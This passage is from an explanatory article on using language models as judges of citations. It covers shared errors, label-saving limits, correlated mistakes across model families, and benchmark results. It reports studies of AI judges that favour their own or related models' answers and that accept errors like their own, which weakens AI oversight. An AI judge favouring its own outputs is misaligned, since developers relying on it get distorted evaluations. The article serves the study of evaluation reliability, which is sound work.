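The scores and the differences between judges stay the same because h changes every judge's error by the same amount, so any statistic calculated from the scores alone is also unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying a shared error requires an external anchor (an outside measure of quality) or further assumptions about the judges or the answers.

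Adding more judges doesn't reduce the error they all share. Suppose each of ten judges makes an error with two independent parts, one shared by all the judges and one of its own, each with a variance of 1. Averaging the ten scores leaves an error variance of 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, compared with 0.1 for a panel without the shared error. The expected variance of the judges' scores around their average is 0.9 in both panels. A developer who saw only this disagreement could not tell the panels apart, even though one has eleven times the error variance of the other.

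An outside measure of quality, or anchor, can also contain errors. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single anchor looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If the judges' shared error has variance 0.5 and the anchor's noise has variance 0.25, the shared error will appear to have variance 0.75. A second anchor can correct this if its errors are independent of both the first anchor's and the judges'. The researcher calculates the judges' errors against each anchor and takes the covariance between the two sets. The anchors' noise cancels out, leaving the shared error's true variance of 0.5.

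Two language models may not be independent enough to serve as anchors. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. When they compared two anchor models from different families, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A researcher could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same judges depending on which anchor they used.

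Further assumptions can replace some of the outside evidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's rates of true and false positives into the calculation of how well a model performs. In the example of 1,000 citations used earlier to explain accuracy, the judge accepted 96.1% of all citations, 98% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. If the researcher knows those last two rates, the share of good citations follows:

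(0.961 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.95

But if the judge actually passed 80% of bad citations, the same calculation would give 89.4%, and the share of bad citations would be more than twice as large. The researcher therefore needs evidence for the assumed rates, usually from human labels.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers often want to know what share of a model's citations are good. Having people check a large sample is expensive, so developers may combine a few human labels with many verdicts from an AI judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much this can save, treating the human labels as correct.

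Dorner and colleagues first show why a judge's verdicts are not enough by themselves. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. A's answers match the judge's on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, while B's match on only 85. The judge therefore ranks A higher, although B is more accurate. The same reversal happens whenever the evaluated models correctly answer every question the judge does, because each additional correct answer differs from the judge's and lowers the model's score.

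A method called prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct this bias. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a very large set of citations. People check a random 100 of them and find that 90 are good, while the judge accepts only 80 of those 100. The developer can add the 10-point difference to the judge's overall rate to get an estimate of 90%. The developer can then average this with the estimate from the labels alone, weighted to minimize expected error.

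With an unlimited number of judge verdicts, the variance of the final estimate is

variance = b(1 − b)(1 − ρ²) / n

where b is the true share of good citations, n is the number of human labels, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. Without the judge, the variance would be b(1 − b)/n. The judge therefore makes each label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can have lower variance than prediction-powered inference. They show that it reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. The result applies when labels and verdicts are yes-or-no, sampling is random, and the method does not use the content of each item to predict when the judge will be wrong.

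"Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the ..." proves a limit on judges that are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. Its main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model produces good output. In that case ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true labels, is at most 0.5, so adding the judge's scores helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels.

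The proof holds the judge's agreement rate and the model's score fixed, and varies how the judge's errors divide between good and bad citations. The squared correlation is largest at one of two extremes, where the judge catches either none of the bad citations or all of them. If it catches none, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it catches all of them, ρ² is at most 1/4 for agreement rates up to two-thirds. Above that, its highest value is

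ρ² = (2x − 1) / 2x

where x is the agreement rate. This approaches 0.5 as x approaches 1. It reaches this value when the judge makes exactly as many errors as the model, all of them false alarms. Half of the citations it rejects are then good.

The example above is a case of this kind. If 900 of 1,000 citations are good, and the judge catches all 100 bad ones but also rejects 100 good ones, both the judge and the model are right 90% of the time. The formula gives ρ² = 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as 180 human labels alone. The standard error of the estimated share of good citations falls from 3.0 to 2.2 percentage points.

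Most judges save fewer labels than this. The judge in the earlier example agreed with the labels on 95.1% of 1,000 citations, but it missed 30 of the 50 bad ones. Its ρ² is 0.18, so 100 labels used with the judge are only as informative as about 122 labels without it. A judge that rejected a random 5% of the same citations would agree with the labels about 90.5% of the time and would, on average, report the correct share of good citations. It would save no labels, because the developer would need them to find out that the reported share was correct.

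Dorner and colleagues found savings below a factor of two in nearly all their tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons. The exceptions were mostly cases where strong models judged much weaker ones. This fits the theory, because the limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the model. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model can save at most a factor of four.

The theorem therefore matters most for models whose citations are usually good. It does not apply to Leung and colleagues' test set, where only 18.4% of citations supported their claims, because a judge that agreed with the labels at least half the time would be right more often than the model. It also may not apply when checking is much easier than answering. For example, a judge with a good catalogue can look up obscure works that a closed-book judge, like the answering model, would have to recall.

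### Evidence that separates the cases

A catalogue lookup gives the judge evidence of whether a cited work exists, even if the judge has no information about it. However, catalogues are incomplete, so a missing record does not prove that a work was invented. Records of corrections and retractions provide the same kind of evidence about whether a work is still current.

If the software that runs a model's search tools keeps a process log of each page the model opens and when, a judge can see whether the model opened the cited page before it wrote the claim. The log would distinguish the two runs in the Saturn example, where the answers were identical. The answering model must not be able to edit the log, or the log becomes another report that needs checking. Even a reliable log cannot show that an opened page influenced the answer. Showing that requires tracing methods, such as changing the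 page and seeing whether the answer changes.

Human labels can provide the outside measure of quality that Afrin and Shihab's result requires, if the labelers consult the sources. A labeler who judges a reference only by how plausible it looks is in much the same position as a closed-book judge. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to biased human evaluators, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers. A fairly small sample of careful labels can be enough to estimate how often a model cites badly. If 10% of its citations are bad, labeling 400 at random gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The sample does not show which of the unchecked citations are bad.

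## Measured overlap between the errors of different models

Theory shows that models can share errors, but how often they do has to be measured. The basic quantity is false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. People who rely on the second model to check the first then don't learn of the error.

### From error rates to false agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the rate of false agreement from each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors. Take a set of claims that are all false. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance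 of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance = FA − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 and has average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is what correlation adds.

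Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. False agreement cannot exceed 5%, because the second model accepts only 5% of false claims. The table shows the same cases for 1,000 false claims.

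| Correlation between errors | Claims both models accept | Share of the first model's 100 errors that the second also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 50% |

The last column matters most when the first model writes the answers and the second judges them. A judge that accepts 5% of false claims in general would accept about 25% of the answering model's errors at a correlation of only 0.3. A false acceptance rate measured on other errors could therefore make the judge look much safer than it is. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims, and warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that the other wrote.

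False agreement also has a lower limit, p₁ + p₂ − 1, which matters when both models accept most false claims. If one accepts 70% of these claims and the other 60%, they must wrongly agree on at least 30%, whatever the correlation.

### A lower bound that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels showing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid the need for labels by pairing each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, as with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both statements, they have accepted the same false claim, and nobody needs to know which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

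For example, suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true statement. False agreement is then 10% and the consistency floor is 6%.

In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. When both models do this, which the researchers call a shared flip, their verdicts look exactly like those of two models that got the pair right. No statistic calculated from the verdicts alone can therefore detect it, much as disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all make.

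The floor is therefore least informative for the most consistent models, whose errors are nearly all flips. In the researchers' tests, it captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement between models' stated verdicts, depending on the dataset, after correction for a tendency to say "yes". On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the floor alone could establish only 2% to 11%.

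A developer could apply the method to citations by using pairs such as "the paper supports this claim" and "the paper does not support this claim". Pairing "supports" with "contradicts" would not work, because a paper may do neither.

### Accuracy matters more than the model's family

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from five families: Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J. The models had 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple factual statements, common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, pairs of texts in which one may follow from the other, and positive and negative film reviews.

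The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They recorded the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A model might represent a claim as false internally and still answer "Yes", so a probe could in principle catch errors that the model's answer alone would not reveal.

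The models answered "Yes" so often that pairs of them falsely agreed on 30.2% of false claims. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers raised the threshold for accepting a claim until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. The table gives the results for one of their two main types of probe.

| | Stated verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
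| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Average correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were no more independent than those of the stated verdicts. The comparison also favours the probes, because the researchers trained them, but not the models, on labelled claims.

Choosing models from different families helped even less. It lowered the average correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rise is partly due to two models that were less accurate than average. Each was the only model in its family, so it could be paired only with models from other families. Without these two models, false agreement was 8.4% for both same-family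 and mixed-family pairs.

Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29% across the datasets. A developer choosing a judge would therefore learn more by comparing its errors with the answering model's than by checking who made the judge. On average, the second probe shared about 60% of the more accurate probe's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both probes accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, and a more accurate truth probe did better, at 0.90.

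### Identical wrong answers

Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong necessarily give the same answer, so testing whether models tend to make the same mistake requires questions with several wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. When two models on the HELM leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

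After accounting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

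Shared mistakes distort the scores a judge gives. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that this judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The invented example below shows why. The judge gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and gives the same wrong answer as the other model on 60% of the questions both get wrong.

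| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 900 |
| Questions that both it and the judge get right | 560 | 760 |
| Questions that both get wrong | 160 | 60 |
| Identical wrong answers | 96 | 36 |
| Score according to the judge | 656 | 796 |

The weaker model gains 96 points from wrong answers that match the judge's and loses 40 from right answers that the judge rejects, while the stronger model gains 36 and loses 140. If the weaker model's wrong answers matched the judge's only at the chance rate of one in three, it would score about 613.

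### Judges that favour similar models

A judge may favour another model's answers because it accepts mistakes it would have made itself, even if it doesn't recognise that model's writing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a similarity measure called CAPA. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa but uses the models' accuracies to calculate the agreement expected by chance.

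Two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would both be right on 64% of them and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

Goel and colleagues had nine models act as closed-book judges, grading free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured similarity between models separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% compared with 41%).

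Models similar to a judge tend to be about as accurate as it is, which could explain why the judge gives them high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This supports the idea that judges accept errors like their own, but it does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, since the researchers did not change how similar any two models were.

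They also compared 130 models across five levels of accuracy. Within each level, they measured how similar each model was to models from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a newer judge may make fewer errors than the one it replaces, but those errors may be more like the answering model's.

Self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers, is hard to establish because a judge might also choose its own answers when they are better, or when it cannot solve the question and picks badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates out the second possibility by testing how often a judge wrongly prefers an answer it did not write. Only 51% of the examples from earlier work remained statistically significant against this baseline, although they accounted for about 90% of the total self-preference measured. Self-preference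 therefore seems to be real but less widespread than earlier tests suggested. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes the same difficulty in research on judges that favour their own model family, where comparing scores alone can mix bias with real differences in quality.

### How much a panel of judges adds

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families each read a short text and decided whether a statement followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. This task resembles checking whether a source supports a claim. Kohli scored the verdicts against the majority view of 100 human annotators on each of 1,000 items.

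The calculation compares correlated votes with independent ones. If each of k judges' errors has variance v and the average correlation between two judges is φ, the average of their errors has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. The average of n independent judges has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

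The nine judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. At the same average correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would carry only as much as about 2.6 independent ones (1 / 0.391).

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456.

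Some of these errors come from the human labels, because some items are ambiguous and the majority view may not be the only reasonable one. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Choosing judges from different families made little difference here too, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers.

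Majority voting can increase the share of wrong answers that judges accept. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examined eight judges of answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge's verdict with the majority of nine such verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the same voting method reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The effect depends on whether most judges would accept a given wrong answer, because voting makes the more common verdict more likely to prevail.

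Correlations between pairs of judges do not show how often a larger panel fails together. Suppose three judges each err on 50 of 100 claims, and any two of them err together on 25, as they would if their errors were independent. All three might still err together on 25 claims, or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That was only 17 problems, so the estimate is uncertain.

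Chen also asked the models science questions with the usual multiple-choice options removed, and found that every model failed on the same 12.7% of them. Multiple-choice tests may hide some shared failures, because with many models and only four options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. A model writing a reference from memory also has no options to choose from.

Judges built in different ways might fail more independently, but the evidence is mixed. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks reasoning step by step with two judges that assess an argument as a whole. The three methods made mostly different errors, but only 15 problems produced any error. By contrast, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models often made the same errors when scoring work against a rubric.

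### Shared training data or difficult questions?

Two models' errors could correlate because their training text ended in the same year, leading both to accept an outdated count of a planet's moons. Their errors could also correlate because a task, such as a long calculation, is hard for both. A judge trained on different text might help with the moon count, but the calculation needs a more capable judge.

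To estimate the effect of item difficulty, Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. Panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets, which by the same formula implies correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Items that are hard for everyone therefore explain only part of the overlap. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since something obvious to people may be hard for every current model.

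Other evidence also suggests that question difficulty does not fully explain the overlap. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In Kim and colleagues' data, difficulty alone cannot explain why two models choose the same wrong answer, although one especially tempting option might.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested closed-book judges on true statements that had been made false by changing a number or a name. To ensure that the errors were detectable, it kept only the changes that GPT-4o caught. Three smaller models from different developers all accepted the same 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers, about three times the 5.1% expected if their errors were independent. For altered names, all three accepted the same 3.1%, about 18 times the expected rate. Although GPT-4o detected these false claims, they may still have been hard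 for all three judges.

Large correlations between models' errors can also be misleading, because the way error is calculated can produce them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause. Each error is the forecast probability minus the actual outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from entirely different sources.

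Models' errors also overlap when they estimate quantities. Some overlap would occur even if the models always gave the same middling number, because they would all be too high on small quantities and too low on large ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by removing the linear relationship between the errors and the size of the true answer. After that correction, the errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 in the more robust calculations, with no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families. The paper lists similar training text, properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. An audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, but the data could not separate the other two.

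Different model families share much of their training text, so a small difference between them does not show that shared data is harmless. A clean test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their errors, but none of these studies does that.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) trained student models on text generated by other models and measured how much a judge favoured students whose training text came from a model related to the judge. The score, which would be zero with no favouritism, averaged 19.3% when the generating model had itself learned from the judge's output, and 8.9% when the generating model and the judge belonged to the same series. Shared training text can therefore cause a judge to favour a model, although this experiment measured preferences between answers, not whether the judge accepted false claims.

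Gorbett and colleagues trained their two probes on separate halves of the labelled claims. This lowered the correlation between the probes' errors by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not lower it for the other. The underlying models' original training was unchanged, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining correlation came from that training.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each altered claim, the judges never all accepted a false one. Of 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three accepted fell from 10 to 0, although the judges' errors still correlated at 0.11 when they read the full abstracts. The judges' training had not changed, so shared training did not prevent them from using the evidence. However, the test was easy because each altered claim directly contradicted its reference.

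### How far these results apply to citations

The formula for false agreement applies to any yes-or-no verdict on a citation, but the correlations measured on factual claims may not apply to such verdicts. Closed-book tests of facts are closest to checking from memory whether a source exists. Kohli's test is closer to checking whether a source supports a claim, because the judges read a text. None of these tests shows whether an answer came from the source it cites.

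Some direct evidence on citations is more encouraging. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* asked ten models for references and searched three databases for the titles. Of the titles named by a single model, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those named by two models and 95.6% of those named by three or more. Agreement would have been a much worse guide if models regularly invented the same references. Plausible names and titles can be combined in so many ways that two models are unlikely to choose the same combination by chance.

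Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they gave models passages with one reference removed, including 50 whose original reference was a published fabrication. Models invented 55% of the references they were asked for, but rarely reproduced the published fabrications. Their titles averaged only 0.34 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. When the models did identify a real paper, they often made the same kind of mistake, giving the right first author but inventing the others.

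These results concern writing references, but a judge can more easily err by accepting an invented title that it would never have produced itself. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the judge to name a source for the claim independently and treating a match as evidence that the work exists. This check would fail to confirm many real but obscure works, since models tend to name the same famous ones.

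Shared errors about a real work can be much more common. Each offline model in Thelwall's test missed more than 80% of the retractions, so by the lower limit given earlier, any two of them must both have missed more than 60%. A second offline model would have added little protection against citing the retracted articles.

The labels in Leung and colleagues' test set offer a rough comparison for support checks. Six judges from three developers helped to label the set, and all six agreed on 870 of the 1,248 verdicts. A human reviewer confirmed these unanimous verdicts, which suggests that few of them were shared errors. But the reviewer was checking the judges' verdicts, and may have missed errors that someone labelling from scratch would have found.

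Judges can also share false alarms. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten judges read identical evidence about 293 claims. Every judge sometimes answered "not enough evidence" for claims labeled as supported or refuted, and many of these verdicts were on the same claims. The evidence may have been incomplete in some cases, or the judges may have applied a stricter standard than the people who wrote the labels.

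None of these studies measures how often a closed-book judge accepts the bad citations of a model trained on similar text. A developer could measure this by having people check a sample of the answering model's citations against the sources, then counting how many of the bad ones the judge accepts. Running the same judge on other models' bad citations would show whether it is more likely to miss this model's errors than theirs.

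## Judges scored against human labels when the source text is supplied

A judge given the cited text can still misread it, and must decide how much the text has to contain to count as support. The human labels used to score these judges also contain errors.

### What early judges got wrong

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven collections of AI-written claims. Each claim has a cited passage and a human label for whether the passage supports it. The passage supports the claim in half of the cases, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything.

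The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Across four of the collections, GPT-4 scored 73%. The older GPT-3.5 reached 78% after training on 13,322 labelled examples, and FLAN-T5, a much smaller model with 770 million parameters, reached 74% after the same training. No judge scored above 62% on ExpertQA, a collection of questions written by specialists.

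Telling GPT-3.5 to check every detail strictly helped little. It accepted fewer unsupported claims but rejected more supported ones. Showing it the user's question did not help either, because it then rejected some passages that supported the claim but did not answer the question.

Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors as a judge. In 66% of them, it had overlooked a detail or read too much into one. For example, it accepted the claim that a man "became a traitor" to his party based on a passage that described him only as a leader who had fallen out of favour.

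Another 27% arose because the human labellers read whole web pages, while the judge saw only the extracts they had copied out as useful. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, Ireland's next possible appearance was in 2026, and its last had come 24 years earlier. GPT-3.5 rejected the citation, and Li and colleagues thought the human label of "supported" could not be reached from the extract alone. But a reader can reach it by subtracting 24 from 2026, as long as they guess which competition the passage means, so even people auditing the labels can misjudge a short passage.

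### Similar scores, different errors

Leung and colleagues tested eight newer judges on one long report covering 25 topics, from calculus to penguins. They had altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or crediting the wrong person. The "finite" Taylor series described earlier was one of these alterations. Each judge read a claim and the text of the cited page, then gave a yes-or-no verdict with a reason.

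For supported citations, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest, to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost 49 times as much per verdict. All eight 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so the test does not establish a ranking. Comparing the judges in pairs might distinguish some of them, since they all read the same 624 citations.

Judges with nearly the same F1 made very different mistakes. The counts below follow from the published F1 scores and error rates.

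| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for good citations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Good citations rejected, out of 115 | 21 | 54 |
| Bad citations accepted, out of 509 | 71 | 12 |

GPT-OSS-120B is the better choice for catching bad citations, although it rejects nearly half of the good ones. GPT-5.4-mini would suit someone who must keep the good citations. The choice also matters when the verdicts are used as a training reward, because the two judges would reward different behavior.

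Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is rejecting good citations. The judges rejected at least 86% of the altered claims, even for the subtlest kinds of alteration, and wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations. But the test contained far more bad citations than good ones, and three of the eight judges accepted more citations in total than were labelled good, so those three must have wrongly accepted more citations than they wrongly rejected.

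The wording of the task also caused errors. When asked separately whether a page was relevant to the claim, all eight judges accepted fewer pages than the human labelers did, between 43% and 72% compared with 79%. The instructions mixed relevance with support by asking, among other things, whether the page gave "supporting information" for the claim. A judge could therefore reject a page on the right topic as irrelevant because it contradicted the claim.

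### Labels that models helped to write

The six models that proposed the labels for this test all agreed on 82% of the decisions about support. The human reviewer settled the rest.

Two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges under test. GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on support. Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap does not explain their findings about cost and quality, partly because the decisions the reviewer settled provide a comparison independent of the six models. On those decisions, Claude Opus 4.6's F1 for support fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.67 to 0.78. GPT-5.4-mini had not helped with the labels.

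Scoring judges only on the disputed decisions puts the two models that helped to write the labels at a disadvantage, whereas the full test favours them. Each of these models agrees with every unanimous label, apart from any verdicts it changes on a second run. Nearly all of its disagreements with the labels therefore fall among the disputed decisions, while other judges' errors can fall anywhere. Leaving the two models out of the ranking would have been cleaner. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) did this with four models that had helped to find errors in its labels. It also found that ambiguous and mistaken labels can change the ranking of judges.

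Reviewing a proposed label also differs from writing one. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) says that asking people to verify a model's output is a "wildly different task" from asking the model to reproduce labels they wrote independently.

This matters most for the claims that the researchers left unaltered. They altered about 60% of the claims, but the labels mark 82% of the citations as unsupported. Unless the altered claims had many more citations than the others, a good number of unaltered claims must have been labelled unsupported too. With no planted error, those labels depend only on how the six models and the reviewer read the page. If that reading was too strict, some verdicts counted as false acceptances were correct. The figures for planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew what they had changed.

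### The same answers, several error rates

Developers often use a judge to estimate what share of a system's citations fail. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five judges score the same citations in answers to scientific questions. Four open-weight models wrote the answers, using either the prompts of two published literature-review systems or a plain baseline. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge.

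The researchers also ran the judges on 208 human-labeled pairs of claims and passages from the SciFact dataset. AttrScore-3B is a small model trained to check whether a source supports a claim, RAGAS is a toolkit for evaluating systems that use retrieval, and DeBERTa-NLI is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

| Judge | Good citations accepted | Bad citations rejected |
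|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The strictest judges reported the highest failure rates, and Goo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to false alarms. However, the table cannot be used to correct those rates, because the SciFact pairs must be harder than the citations that the systems actually produced. DeBERTa-NLI accepted only a quarter of the good citations in the SciFact pairs. If it had done the same in the scientific answers, it would have flagged at least 75% of all the citations there, but it flagged about 18%.

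Two judges could report the same failure rate and still flag different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three of the judges on 300 citations from the answers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judges | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
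| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 |

The last column is twice the number flagged by both judges, divided by the total number of flags. For AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o, that is 10/33. These two judges agreed on 92% of the citations because both accepted nearly all of them.

The judges disagree partly because some are stricter than others. Even if DeBERTa-NLI had flagged everything that AttrScore-3B did, their agreement would have been only 0.39, because one flagged four times as many citations as the other. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o could have reached 0.79 but reached only 0.30, so strictness alone does not explain their disagreement. The 300 citations had no human labels, so nobody knows which judge was right. Goo and colleagues add that a vote among the judges would not settle this, for the reasons given earlier about panels.

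### Setting the threshold from labelled bad citations

Three of the judges score each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim. On SciFact, they ranked good citations above bad ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but their thresholds for accepting a citation differed much more. Goo and colleagues therefore kept the cheapest judge, AttrScore-3B, and used labelled data to set its threshold through split conformal prediction.

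The developer first chooses a tolerance α, the largest acceptable chance of missing a bad citation. The next step is to collect n citations known to be bad, have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the k-th score in this list:

τ = s₍ₖ₎, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The system then flags every citation that scores τ or lower.

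Suppose the developer has 99 labelled bad citations and will tolerate missing 10%. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.42, the system flags every citation scoring 0.42 or less and has at least a 90% chance of catching a new bad citation.

The proof needs only one assumption, called exchangeability. It means that the new bad citation is the same kind as the 99 labelled ones, so all orderings of the 100 scores are equally likely.

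1. The new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100.
2. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 of the labelled scores lie below it.
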